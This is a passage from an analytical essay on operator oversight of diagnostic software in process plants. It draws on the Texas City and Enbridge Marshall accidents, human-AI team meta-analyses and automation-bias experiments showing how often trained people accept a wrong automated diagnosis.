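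A classifier that relied on the level reading would probably have reached the same conclusion as the operator. If its engineers had trained it on earlier start-ups, it might also have learned to treat an overfull tower as normal, because most of those start-ups had high levels too. Subtracting the flow out of the tower from the flow in would have worked better. At about 10:10 a.m. the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day going in and 4,100 coming out. The outflow reading was also wrong, since probably nothing was coming out, but the two readings still implied that the tower was gaining almost 16,000 barrels a day. The control system showed them on separate screens and did not calculate the difference. The Milford Haven refinery had lacked the same calculation in 1994.

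On the evening of 25 July 2010, an Enbridge oil pipeline burst in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan, during a planned shutdown. Within five minutes, software that compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it correctly raised its most severe leak alarm. The control room dismissed the alarm, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). The analyst responsible for the software blamed column separation, a bubble of vapour in a pipe that is not completely full. The alarm then cleared, as it always did once the oil stopped flowing, which reassured the operators.

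Early the next morning the staff restarted the line. They pumped in about 396,000 gallons an hour, but after nearly an hour the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062. The pressure just beyond Marshall stayed close to zero, and the operator wondered aloud whether the line was leaking. The analyst told the shift leader that the alarm was false, a supervisor approved another attempt, and the staff pumped for half an hour more. The two restarts accounted for 81% of the 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres) spilled. More than 17 hours after the rupture, a gas company worker phoned to report oil in a creek.

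Better software might have made the bubble theory less convincing, for instance by showing that bubbles usually form where a pipe changes height and that the land around Marshall is nearly flat. But the staff had already dismissed many correct alarms, so an automatic stop would have been more reliable. Enbridge required operators to shut the line down if they could not clear a bubble within ten minutes. If software had enforced that rule, most of the oil pumped during the restarts would not have reached the wetland.

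### Knowledge that no sensor records

An operator may know that a technician is working on a valve, that someone replaced a thermometer yesterday or that a supplier has changed the feed. Software that receives only sensor readings can misclassify the effects of maintenance as a fault, or rely on an instrument that everyone on site knows is broken. At Texas City, operators had reported before the start-up that the level instrument and the sight glass needed repair, which was a reason to doubt the reading of 78%.

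The best reply is that much of this knowledge can go into the software. A language model can read all the work orders, logbooks and handover notes each time an alarm goes off. People often pass such knowledge on badly. The night operator who had filled the equipment at Texas City left about an hour before his shift ended, and the logbook recorded only that he had brought some liquid into the unit. The day operator thought only the tower had been filled, but the pipes and heat exchangers were full as well. At Marshall, the shift leader who took over that evening heard nothing about the leak alarm.

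Extra knowledge can also support the wrong diagnosis. An inspection device was inside the Marshall pipeline that night, so Enbridge had taken one pumping station out of service. The operator therefore expected a difficult restart with low pressures and did not question them when they occurred. The information was true, but it made a burst pipe look like a routine restart problem.

Some knowledge will never reach a database, such as what a field operator has just seen or smelled. Residents near Marshall began reporting a strong smell of gas or oil about three and a half hours after the rupture, and firefighters went out to look for the source. Nobody in the control room heard about it. The software could not have received the reports either, but a person could have telephoned and asked. A plant can use such knowledge by asking the operator for a particular fact, without necessarily giving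 the operator the final decision.

### Do two judges beat one?

Suppose that software gets the diagnosis right in 80 cases out of 100 and an operator gets it right in 70, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The 100 cases would divide like this:

| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 56 | 24 |
| Software wrong | 14 | 6 |

Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right in 94 cases, but real operators have to work that out. In 38 cases only one of the two is right, and in 24 of those it is the software. An operator who makes the final choice must therefore choose correctly in more than 24 of the 38 to do better than the software alone. Tossing a coin would give 75 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 80 for the software alone.

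When the operator and the software make different mistakes, combining their judgments can improve the diagnosis, but only with some way of telling who is right. Kim's language models had trouble with this too when they received a specialist model's prediction. The possible improvement is smaller when the operator and the software tend to fail together. They may rely on the same broken sensor, or the operator may see the software's answer before forming an opinion. If the operator is right only in cases where the software is also right, the operator can't correct any of the software's mistakes.

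*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It expressed differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scores. On this scale, 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

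When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. When identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 55%, not much better than guessing, and the two together scored only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Their data fit this explanation but are not a direct test of it.

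Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled separate parts of the work, which gives some support for separating diagnosis from action. However, those experiments may have differed in other ways, and the researchers checked only small samples of the data their agents extracted.

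Both analyses average over very different tasks, and many participants were students or people recruited online, so the figures don't carry over directly to a control room. An operator can also get more evidence, which someone sorting bird photographs can't. If the software diagnoses a faulty temperature sensor and the operator suspects the valve, a second thermometer can show which diagnosis is right. This is the best reason to expect a trained operator to choose well between two diagnoses, provided there is time and the plant has the instrument.

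A plant can also let either the person or the software stop the process, without deciding which is right. If the 100 cases in the table were all dangerous faults, and being wrong meant missing the danger, the process would keep running in only the 6 cases that both missed, compared with 20 if the software judged alone. There would also be more unnecessary shutdowns, because a false alarm from either would be enough to cause one. Enbridge's arrangement was the reverse in practice, since the leak alarm had no effect until a person agreed with it.

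### Faults nobody has modelled

A specialist model picks from a fixed list of faults, and a simulator can test an action only against faults someone built into it. But an operator who understands the equipment can work out from first principles what might be happening. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat the variability of human performance as a liability, even though few of their procedures and automated systems would work without it.

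But people also reason from what they have seen before. Few of the Enbridge staff had ever experienced a rupture, but they had often seen bubbles set off the leak alarm, so when a rupture occurred, they diagnosed it as a bubble. The operators at Three Mile Island had trained mainly for normal operation, with little preparation for a serious accident. A classifier would have had the same problem, with few past examples of either fault to learn from.

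Language models have weakened this argument too, since they are not limited to a fixed list. In Alhazmi's simulations, Claude Sonnet 5 named the right cause in every dangerous run without having been trained on that plant. But engineers had already modelled these faults, so the result doesn't show how a language model or an operator would handle a fault that nobody had foreseen.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, but are less effective when they are. She also recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Shutting down safely often doesn't require a diagnosis, and engineers can work out the cause afterwards. An operator's reasoning is therefore most useful where the process changes slowly enough to give them time to think and stopping it would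 be costly or dangerous.

### Production against safety

Suppose the software estimates a 30% chance that a valve in the hot reactor is sticking. Cutting the feed will lose some production, but carrying on might lead to a runaway reaction. Better sensors could make the estimate more accurate, but they can't determine how much risk to the workers is acceptable for a day's output. Many people think a person should make that choice and answer for it.

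But the person who decides can be a manager or engineer rather than the operator on the night shift. Managers and engineers can decide in advance, with time to think, that the process must stop at a certain temperature or after ten minutes of unexplained flow, and a trip then carries out their decision. Leaving the choice to the control room can make it worse, because the operator has a schedule to keep and usually wants to get the plant running. The Enbridge staff knew about the ten-minute rule but kept pumping for most of an hour, partly because a draft procedure allowed more time.

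Formal authority does not guarantee a real choice. The NTSB found that Enbridge's operators had the final say on stopping the flow and did not have to fear punishment for it. In practice they deferred to the analyst, whose job was only to say whether the alarm was valid. At Texas City, supervisors put off repairing the level instrument because the maintenance schedule left too little time. The CSB traced the accident partly to cost-cutting and production pressure from senior executives, who were far from the control room.

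By this argument, identifiable people should decide how much risk the plant will run, including whoever sets the limits and the budget. It is also a reason to keep the operator in the decision when the limits don't cover the situation and the operator can judge the evidence. An operator who has to approve advice without being able to check it will get the blame for a decision the software effectively made, whoever is legally liable.

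### Taking over when the machine fails

Even people who trust the software often want an operator in reserve. Bainbridge explained why this is harder than it sounds. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Designers see the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that they could not work out how to automate, including the abnormal situations.
2. Those situations call for skills that fade without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new setting with a few well-timed changes. Someone out of practice overshoots and sets the process swinging, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections.
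3. Knowledge of the plant fades as well. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The first people to supervise an automated plant may have learned on a manual one, but their successors won't have.
4. An operator who takes over suddenly doesn't know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.
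5. Watching the automation does not solve this. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. So the plant needs alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail.
6. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

Approving the computer's decisions raises a similar problem. The plant installed the computer because it could decide faster or take more into account than the operator, yet the operator has to judge whether its decisions are right. In practice, the operator can only check whether they look acceptable. Following the computer's advice also gives the operator no practice in working out problems.

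As automation becomes more reliable, operators get less practice at handling failures. If a system fails only once in five years, its operators may never have handled a real failure, so Bainbridge thought that the most successful systems might need the most spending on training. She also thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

Her paper drew on the research of its time and did not measure how much skill operators lose. Almost thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) reviewed the problem in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

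A human reserve is still possible. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses to particular faults. This costs money, and a plant that bought automation to save on staff may be reluctant to spend it. Texas City had cut its central training department from 28 people to eight, and its operators had no simulator for practising start-ups. Bainbridge did not think a person could take over at all when a failure develops within seconds. Such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process.

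### The case for acting without a person

Speed is the clearest advantage of automatic action. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps correctly started on their own, and the operators then overrode them. But this mainly supports using simple protective equipment. An AI system that checks its proposals in a simulation may take minutes, as some of Vyas and Mercangöz's did, though it can still be quicker than an operator who is busy with another unit.

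Software is also more consistent in some ways. It does not get tired, whereas the operators at Texas City were probably fatigued after working 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. It can apply a ten-minute rule the same way at the end of a night shift as at the start. But its mistakes can be consistent too. If ten plants install the same model, it may misread the same fault at all ten, while ten different operators probably wouldn't all make the same mistake.

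People cope especially badly with alarm floods. More than 100 alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the printer that listed them fell more than an hour behind. In September 2022, a naphtha release and fire killed two employees at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio. According to Chemistry World, more than 3,700 alarms had gone off in the preceding 12 hours, or about one every 12 seconds. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the alarms had overwhelmed and distracted the operators and delayed their response to critical ones. Nobody can investigate a new alarm every 12 seconds, but software can process them all and group those that may share a cause, which would help even if the operator still made every decision.

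Some plants have too few people for the careful human check that the five arguments assume. BP did not assign a second control-room operator to the Texas City start-up, although a staffing assessment had recommended one. The supervisor who knew the unit left that morning for a family emergency, and nobody with the same experience replaced him. With so few people, a system that waits for approval may act too late, and the time allowed for a veto may run out before anyone has looked at the evidence.

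Operators who run a site remotely lose another advantage, because they may have no more information than the software. Enbridge ran the Michigan pipeline from Edmonton, in western Canada, where control-room staff were each responsible for several lines. On the morning after the rupture, a shift leader asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipe near Marshall. The manager was content for the control room to start the line a third time. He didn't think anyone needed to check the pipe, because nobody had phoned to report a leak, but the call about the oil in the creek came an hour later.

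## How often do operators accept a wrong diagnosis?

In a simulated plant built to test this, 18 of 42 trained students accepted a wrong diagnosis from their software. Most of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to detect the error. In other experiments with a very similar simulation, acceptance rates ranged from about 5% to 75% and were lowest among people who had already seen the software fail. Working operators may accept wrong diagnoses more or less often than this, but the recent experiments closest to their job did not measure it.

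### One wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges. Nine faults could disrupt it, including blocked, leaking and stuck-open valves and defective sensors. After an alarm, the student had to find the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair took a minute, during which the student controlled the affected equipment by hand. If the student chose the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red.

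To see a reading, the student had to click on a tank, flow meter or trend graph, which then showed its values for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough to identify most faults. For the hardest ones, the student also had to adjust a control and watch what happened. While diagnosing faults, the student also had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon about twice a minute to confirm radio contact.

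Fourteen students worked without help, and the other 42 used one of three versions of a diagnostic aid. The first gave only a diagnosis, and the second added a list of actions for the student to carry out. The third carried out the actions itself once the student confirmed them, so it was a human-in-the-loop system. All the students had passed a test on the procedures. The researchers told those with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

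| | Correct diagnoses, first 18 faults | Wrong diagnosis on the 19th fault |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 91% | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Diagnosis only | About 100% | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | About 100% | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Diagnosis and actions, after approval | About 100% | 5 of 14 (36%) |

While the aid was right, the students who had it found the cause faster than those without it, controlled the plant better and reported a lower workload. Those with the approval version took 21 seconds on average to order the right repair, compared with 28 seconds for the other two versions, even though all three gave the same diagnosis. They seem to have been faster because they checked less, since they spent less time on verification than the students who received only a diagnosis.

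Thirteen of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the 19th fault correctly, so it was not unusually hard. The differences between the three versions of the aid are too small to mean much, because a single student changes a group's rate by seven percentage points. Even the combined rate of 43% is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 58%.

Despite the errors on the last fault, the students with an aid were right more often overall, in about 98% of the 19 cases against 91% for those without. A less accurate aid could have tipped the balance. If the aid is right in a share *r* of cases, and people catch 57% of its errors as they did here, then:

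share of correct diagnoses = r + 0.57 × (1 − r)

This equals the unaided 91% when *r* is about 0.79, so an aid that was right less than 79% of the time would have done more harm than good. People who saw more errors would probably catch more of them, which would lower the threshold. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite earlier work that puts the threshold at 70–75%. Liang and Sin's single network for the Tennessee Eastman process, which identified 68% of the difficult faults, would fall below both thresholds. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. For a plant that installs an aid to catch rare, dangerous faults, the 43% matters more than the average.

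### Checking without taking it in

Failure to check can explain only some of the students' errors. Manzey and colleagues used the simulator's record of every click to see which readings each student had opened. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had left out at least one necessary reading. The other 11 had opened all of them, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid.

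During the 18 correct diagnoses, the students opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, and this share did not fall as the session went on. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which is a sensible way to save effort. But checking suffered where it was laborious. On the hardest faults, students with the approval version tended to look at the readings but skip the control adjustment that would have told two possible causes apart.

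The students who caught the error differed from the rest mainly in that they spent much more time on each reading when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis. The students who accepted the diagnosis went through the readings at the same pace as when the aid had been right.

Operators can accept a wrong diagnosis in at least three ways. Suppose a reactor is hot because its cooling valve is stuck, but the software reports a drifting temperature sensor. A second thermometer would show that the reactor really is hot.

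- An operator who does not check approves the diagnosis without opening the second thermometer's reading.
- An operator who discounts the evidence sees that the second thermometer also reads hot, but decides that the software must know better.
- An operator who looks without taking it in opens the reading, glances at it and approves the diagnosis, and could not say a moment later what the temperature was.

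Requiring operators to open the second reading before they approve would help only with the first error. In the third case, the plant's records would show that the operator had followed the rule, so a log of opened screens is poor evidence that a person reviewed a diagnosis.

### Stopping the simulation to ask

The click records could not show whether students had discounted the readings or looked at them without taking them in, so Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 new engineering students and the approval version of the aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical wrong diagnosis. The student then had to state what the aid had proposed, which readings they had checked and how the critical readings compared.

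Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was much lower, and the fourth could not recall how two readings compared. Only the fifth knew about all the contradictory evidence, and he could not clearly explain why he had accepted the diagnosis. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall every reading they had checked.

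The researchers conclude that people can look at a reading without processing it. However, the three students who misreported the nitrogen flow all gave the value that would have fitted the aid's diagnosis. They may have read the display carelessly and filled in what they expected, or they may have read it correctly and misremembered it after deciding. A questionnaire given after the decision can't rule out the second explanation, and the evidence comes from only four people. The difference may matter little in practice, because either way the students came to believe that the flow fitted the diagnosis.

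### How one failure changes trust and checking

The second experiment also varied the diagnoses students received before the critical one. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and half did not. Within each half, some then received 5 correct diagnoses and others 20. The table shows how many students accepted the critical wrong diagnosis at the end.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
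|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 20% accepted the wrong diagnosis. Seeing one earlier failure reduced this to under 5%, which suggests that operators should see some failures during training. Every student who worked with the aid had received a warning, so a warning alone was much less effective than seeing a failure.

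The researchers also asked the students to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. Trust rose while the aid was right, dropped steeply after one wrong diagnosis and then took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students who had seen an early failure kept checking more thoroughly even after their trust recovered. Over the longer sessions, they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap lasted to the end. The extra checking did not measurably slow them down. A survey of how much operators trust their software is therefore a weak guide to how well they check it.

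The rate for students without an earlier failure was about half that of the first experiment. Their extra day of practice may have helped, but the groups were so small that the difference could also be due to chance. In two earlier experiments from the same line of research, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Because the rates vary this much among similar people on a similar task, no single percentage can represent human reliability in a plant's safety calculations.

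### Sleepy operators checked more

The same laboratory tested whether tired operators rely more on the diagnostic aid. Each of 32 engineering students worked one session by day and another between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, which was the day session for half the students and the night session for the others.

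Seven of 16 students accepted the wrong diagnosis during the day, almost the same share as in the first experiment, but only 1 of 16 did at night. The sleepy students opened more of the necessary readings (97% against 92%) and took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. They apparently knew they were impaired and compensated by taking more care. This took more effort, and they responded more slowly to the radio check.

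The experiment shows that the error rate depends on how people choose to use their attention, as well as on how much they have. It doesn't show that fatigue makes a control room safer. The participants were young volunteers who stayed up for one night, knew that this was unusual and had little else to do. People who are tired for weeks on end, as the operators at Texas City probably were, may no longer notice that they need to be careful.

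Incomplete checking also caused daytime errors in this experiment. The seven students who accepted the wrong diagnosis opened only about 76% of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 95% for the nine who caught it. Their checking declined over time, and on the critical fault they opened about 62%, while the other nine opened all of them. In this case, records of which readings the students opened would have helped to identify those at risk.

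### The attention account

Earlier work by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka explained automation bias as a mental shortcut. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) shifted the emphasis to attention. They argued that complacency and most automation bias arise when the operator moves attention from the automated task to something else, to a degree that depends on the person, the situation and the machine. On this account, errors usually occur because the operator missed evidence, and less often because the operator saw it and weighed it badly.

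The two experiments by Manzey and colleagues fit this fairly well. Of the 29 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis, 13 had not opened all the necessary readings, and only one demonstrably knew that the readings contradicted the aid. It is unclear whether the 11 in the first experiment who opened them all noticed the conflict, because nobody asked them what they had seen, but their quick pace suggests they did not.

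The researchers also propose a mechanism by which attention drifts away and comes back:

1. The aid gives a correct diagnosis, and the operator's trust in it grows.
2. The operator puts a little less effort into checking the next one.
3. Since the aid is usually right, nothing bad happens, and the time saved is useful for other work. The lighter check becomes a habit.
4. When the aid is wrong and the operator finds out, trust falls sharply and checking becomes more careful. One failure has far more effect than one success.

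The last step has good support, but the evidence for the gradual decline is weaker. In the second experiment, trust grew with each success, but students did not check the necessary readings significantly less, and those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to go wrong than those who had seen five. A few hours may be too short for such a habit to form. A decline that was barely detectable in the laboratory might become large among operators who work with the same software for years.

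The fourth step also requires the operator to discover the mistake. In the simulator, a wrong repair left the warning light on. In a plant, an operator may wrongly approve "sensor drift", a technician may replace the healthy sensor, and the real fault may then clear for some other reason. Everyone will then count the diagnosis as correct. If no one tells operators which diagnoses were wrong, they can't adjust how carefully they check.

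The design of the approval step may also affect how much operators check. In the approval version, students could start a repair fastest by confirming the diagnosis, and they confirmed quickly. In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), which Manzey and colleagues describe, the most automated aid acted after a fixed wait unless the operator vetoed it, so agreeing did not speed up the repair. Participants spent more time checking its diagnoses than those of an aid that only recommended actions. The two aids put people under different time pressure and practice also affected the results, so the comparison is not clean. Still, a fixed pause might lead operators to check more than a button they can press at once.

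### From students to operators

The engineering students resembled new control-room staff in some ways and had learned the task well, but the simulator was easier than a real plant. It had nine known faults, one alarm at a time, and readings that showed whether a diagnosis was right if the student checked them properly. In a real plant, the second thermometer may be missing or unreliable. An operator would then have better reasons to discount contrary evidence, so this may happen more often than the single case in the second experiment suggests.

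The stakes were also lower. A student who ordered the wrong repair lost some time, while an operator might cause a fire and have to answer for it. Fear of the consequences could make operators more careful, or more willing to side with the software to avoid blame. Each student in the first experiment also faced just one wrong diagnosis. The 43% therefore applies to a first failure after a perfect record, and is little help in predicting how people would respond to the tenth failure of a system that everyone knows to be unreliable.

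Professionals make the same kind of mistake. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. The two locations call for different responses. Pilots made more correct decisions when an aid identified the location correctly. When the aid was wrong, they did worse than with no aid, although they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that the advice didn't fit.

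Experience seems to reduce the risk of accepting wrong advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies of such experts that did find a bias found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies used paid online workers, who had little reason to examine the advice carefully. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of teaching decisions, wrong AI suggestions misled tutors too, but less often than online workers.

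Two experiments report rates that look much lower than 43%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials of an identification task, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%.

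Most of the apparent disagreement may come from the studies using different denominators. Manzey and colleagues reported the share of people given a wrong diagnosis who accepted it. If we instead divide the 18 errors in their first experiment by all 798 diagnoses the aid gave, the rate is 2.3%. A supplier's claim that operators wrongly accept only 2% of diagnoses is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the diagnoses were wrong. Another difference is that the pathologists had already made their own judgement, whereas a control-room operator often sees the software's answer before making one.

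At the other extreme, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who used ChatGPT to answer factual questions ended up agreeing with it in 9 of the 13 instances where its first answer was wrong. The researchers were studying what makes people rely on an answer, and 13 instances are far too few for a reliable rate.

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) is the recent work closest to industrial diagnosis. In it, 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran the simulated formaldehyde plant with different kinds of support, and one group of 23 had an AI system to advise them. The study measured how fast and accurately people responded to the fault and what happened to the plant, but not how often they accepted wrong advice, so it gives no comparable figure.

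*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to answering this question. Thirty people diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. The agent's accuracy affected how well they performed but had no significant effect on how much they trusted it. If this result holds with more participants, it is worrying, because people who trust a poor system as much as a good one won't know when to check its diagnoses more carefully. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) found that people also did worse when the agent's diagnosis was uncertain. Operators are therefore likely to get the least help from the software on the faults it has trouble diagnosing.

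People are still less likely to correct a mistake by newer AI when doing so takes more effort, as with the capsule's hardest faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, as did those with a favourable view of AI. In a plant, an operator can usually accept the software's diagnosis with one click, but rejecting it may mean phoning a field operator and writing a justification.

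None of these figures covers omission errors. In the capsule simulation, an alarm always announced the fault, and *What is Human in Judgment?* tested only how people responded to advice they had received. If the software doesn't flag a sticking valve, the operator has nothing to approve or reject, and the rates above don't measure how often the operator would notice the fault.

### Rejecting good advice

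Operators can also reject a correct diagnosis. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, this error was more common than following wrong advice, among both the public and the cadets. The cadets' training and experience seem to have protected them against bad advice without making them more willing to take good advice. A plant that focuses only on preventing automation bias could therefore make its operators more suspicious and lead them to make more mistakes.

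False alarms are a common cause. The staff at Marshall dismissed a correct leak alarm partly because they were used to dismissing such alarms. If 19 of the last 20 leak alarms were false, an operator who dismissed them all was right 95% of the time and saved a good deal of work, but missed a real leak. As with complacency, each time the operator dismisses an alarm without checking and nothing happens, it becomes easier to do so again. In both cases the operator judges the advice by the software's record instead of checking the readings on the screen, which could settle the matter.

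Zhang and colleagues review research on why people undervalue an imperfect aid. One explanation is that people expect a machine to be perfect, so they give a single error too much weight. Another is that people who trust themselves more than the machine tend to ignore its advice, particularly in familiar situations. They are often more confident than their results justify. This second explanation applies well to an experienced operator facing what looks like a routine fault.

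Telling people how accurate a system is may not be enough for them to judge its reliability correctly. In an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, which Zhang and colleagues describe, participants ran a simulated warehouse with an aid that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told some participants that it was 60% reliable, others 75% and others 90%. After using it, those told 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% gave more accurate estimates. Overstating a system's accuracy to correct for this would be dangerous, because operators would have less reason to check its diagnoses of serious faults.

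According to research that Zhang and colleagues review, errors on easy tasks damage trust more than errors on hard ones, because people notice them more readily. If a diagnostic system does well on complicated faults but occasionally blames a valve when any operator can see that a pump has stopped, operators may start to ignore it altogether, even on the complicated faults, where they need its help most. A plant choosing between two systems with the same overall accuracy therefore has reason to prefer the one that gets the obvious faults right.

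## Does more automation leave operators worse prepared when it fails?

In laboratory experiments, people with more automation perform better while it works and, on average, worse when it fails and they have to carry on by hand. It is still unclear whether this is true of licensed operators, because the main experiment with them made a valve fail, not the automation. None of this research followed operators for months or years, and a loss of diagnostic skill would probably take that long to show.

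### The trade-off

Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Automation that does more of the work helps more while it runs, but leaves the operator more to take over when it stops.

Suppose the software for the hot reactor crashes while the cooling valve is sticking. An operator who has been working through the readings already knows that the cooling flow isn't following the controller's demand and can continue from there, but one who has only been approving the software's proposals has to start the diagnosis while the reactor gets hotter. Bainbridge also describes how operators' skills and knowledge of the process fade, which is another reason to expect trouble.

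A plant may still be better off with the automation. Say it saves an amount *g* on each fault it handles, costs an extra *c* each time it fails, and fails on a share *p* of faults. Then:

average gain per fault = (1 − p) × g − p × c

If the automation saves $1,000 of production for each fault it handles correctly, and each failure leads to a $20,000 shutdown that a better-prepared operator would have avoided, it pays as long as it fails on fewer than one fault in 21. If each failure leads to a $10 million fire, it pays only if it fails on fewer than about one in 10,000. Plant managers therefore need to know how much worse their operators would do when the automation fails.

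### What 18 experiments found

The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, later defended it in a reply to critics, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where "DOA" stands for degree of automation.

Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The researchers ranked manual work 0, the least automated system 1, the next 2, and so on. They then ranked the outcomes, such as how well people controlled a process, and treated two systems as tied if their results did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

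Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of systems and checks whether the more automated one also had the higher outcome:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau runs from 1, when the two rankings match, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. For example, one aid for the hot reactor might name the cause, a second might also recommend an action, and a third might also carry it out. If people do best with the third and equally well with the other two, two of the three pairs of aids are in the same order in both rankings and one pair is tied on performance. Tau is then 0.67, or 0.82 with the usual correction for ties.

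The researchers calculated tau for each experiment and averaged the results:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

The most consistent of these results is that more automation helps in routine work. The results after a breakdown are less consistent, with worse performance under more automation in five of the nine experiments. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not differ in four and improved in two. Workload fell in six experiments and rose in two, and the average effect just missed statistical significance.

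These numbers show the direction and consistency of an effect, but not its size. An experiment in which people took one second longer to recover counts as much as one in which they took ten minutes longer, provided both differences were significant. Small experiments often miss real effects, which the method then records as ties. The meta-analysis therefore supports the trade-off in general but can't provide a value for *c* in the formula above.

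The situation-awareness result also depends on how the researchers defined awareness. Besides testing directly what people knew, they counted commission and omission errors as signs of lost awareness. This is usually reasonable, but a person can know the readings and still defer to the machine, as one student in the capsule experiments did.

### Where the costs seem to begin

Six of the experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose actions. The pattern was much stronger in these six, with an average tau of 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable once automation starts choosing actions.

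They attribute this to the generation effect, in which people remember what they work out themselves better than what they are told. An operator who has to decide how far to cut the feed must think about how hot the reactor is, how fast it is warming and how much cooling is left. If the software then stops, that operator already knows most of what the next decision requires, while one who was only told to "cut feed by a fifth" may not.

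The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for such a sharp boundary. The researchers looked for it only after seeing the main results. The −0.90 is an average of two results, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Both experiments came from the Berlin group that ran the space-capsule simulation.

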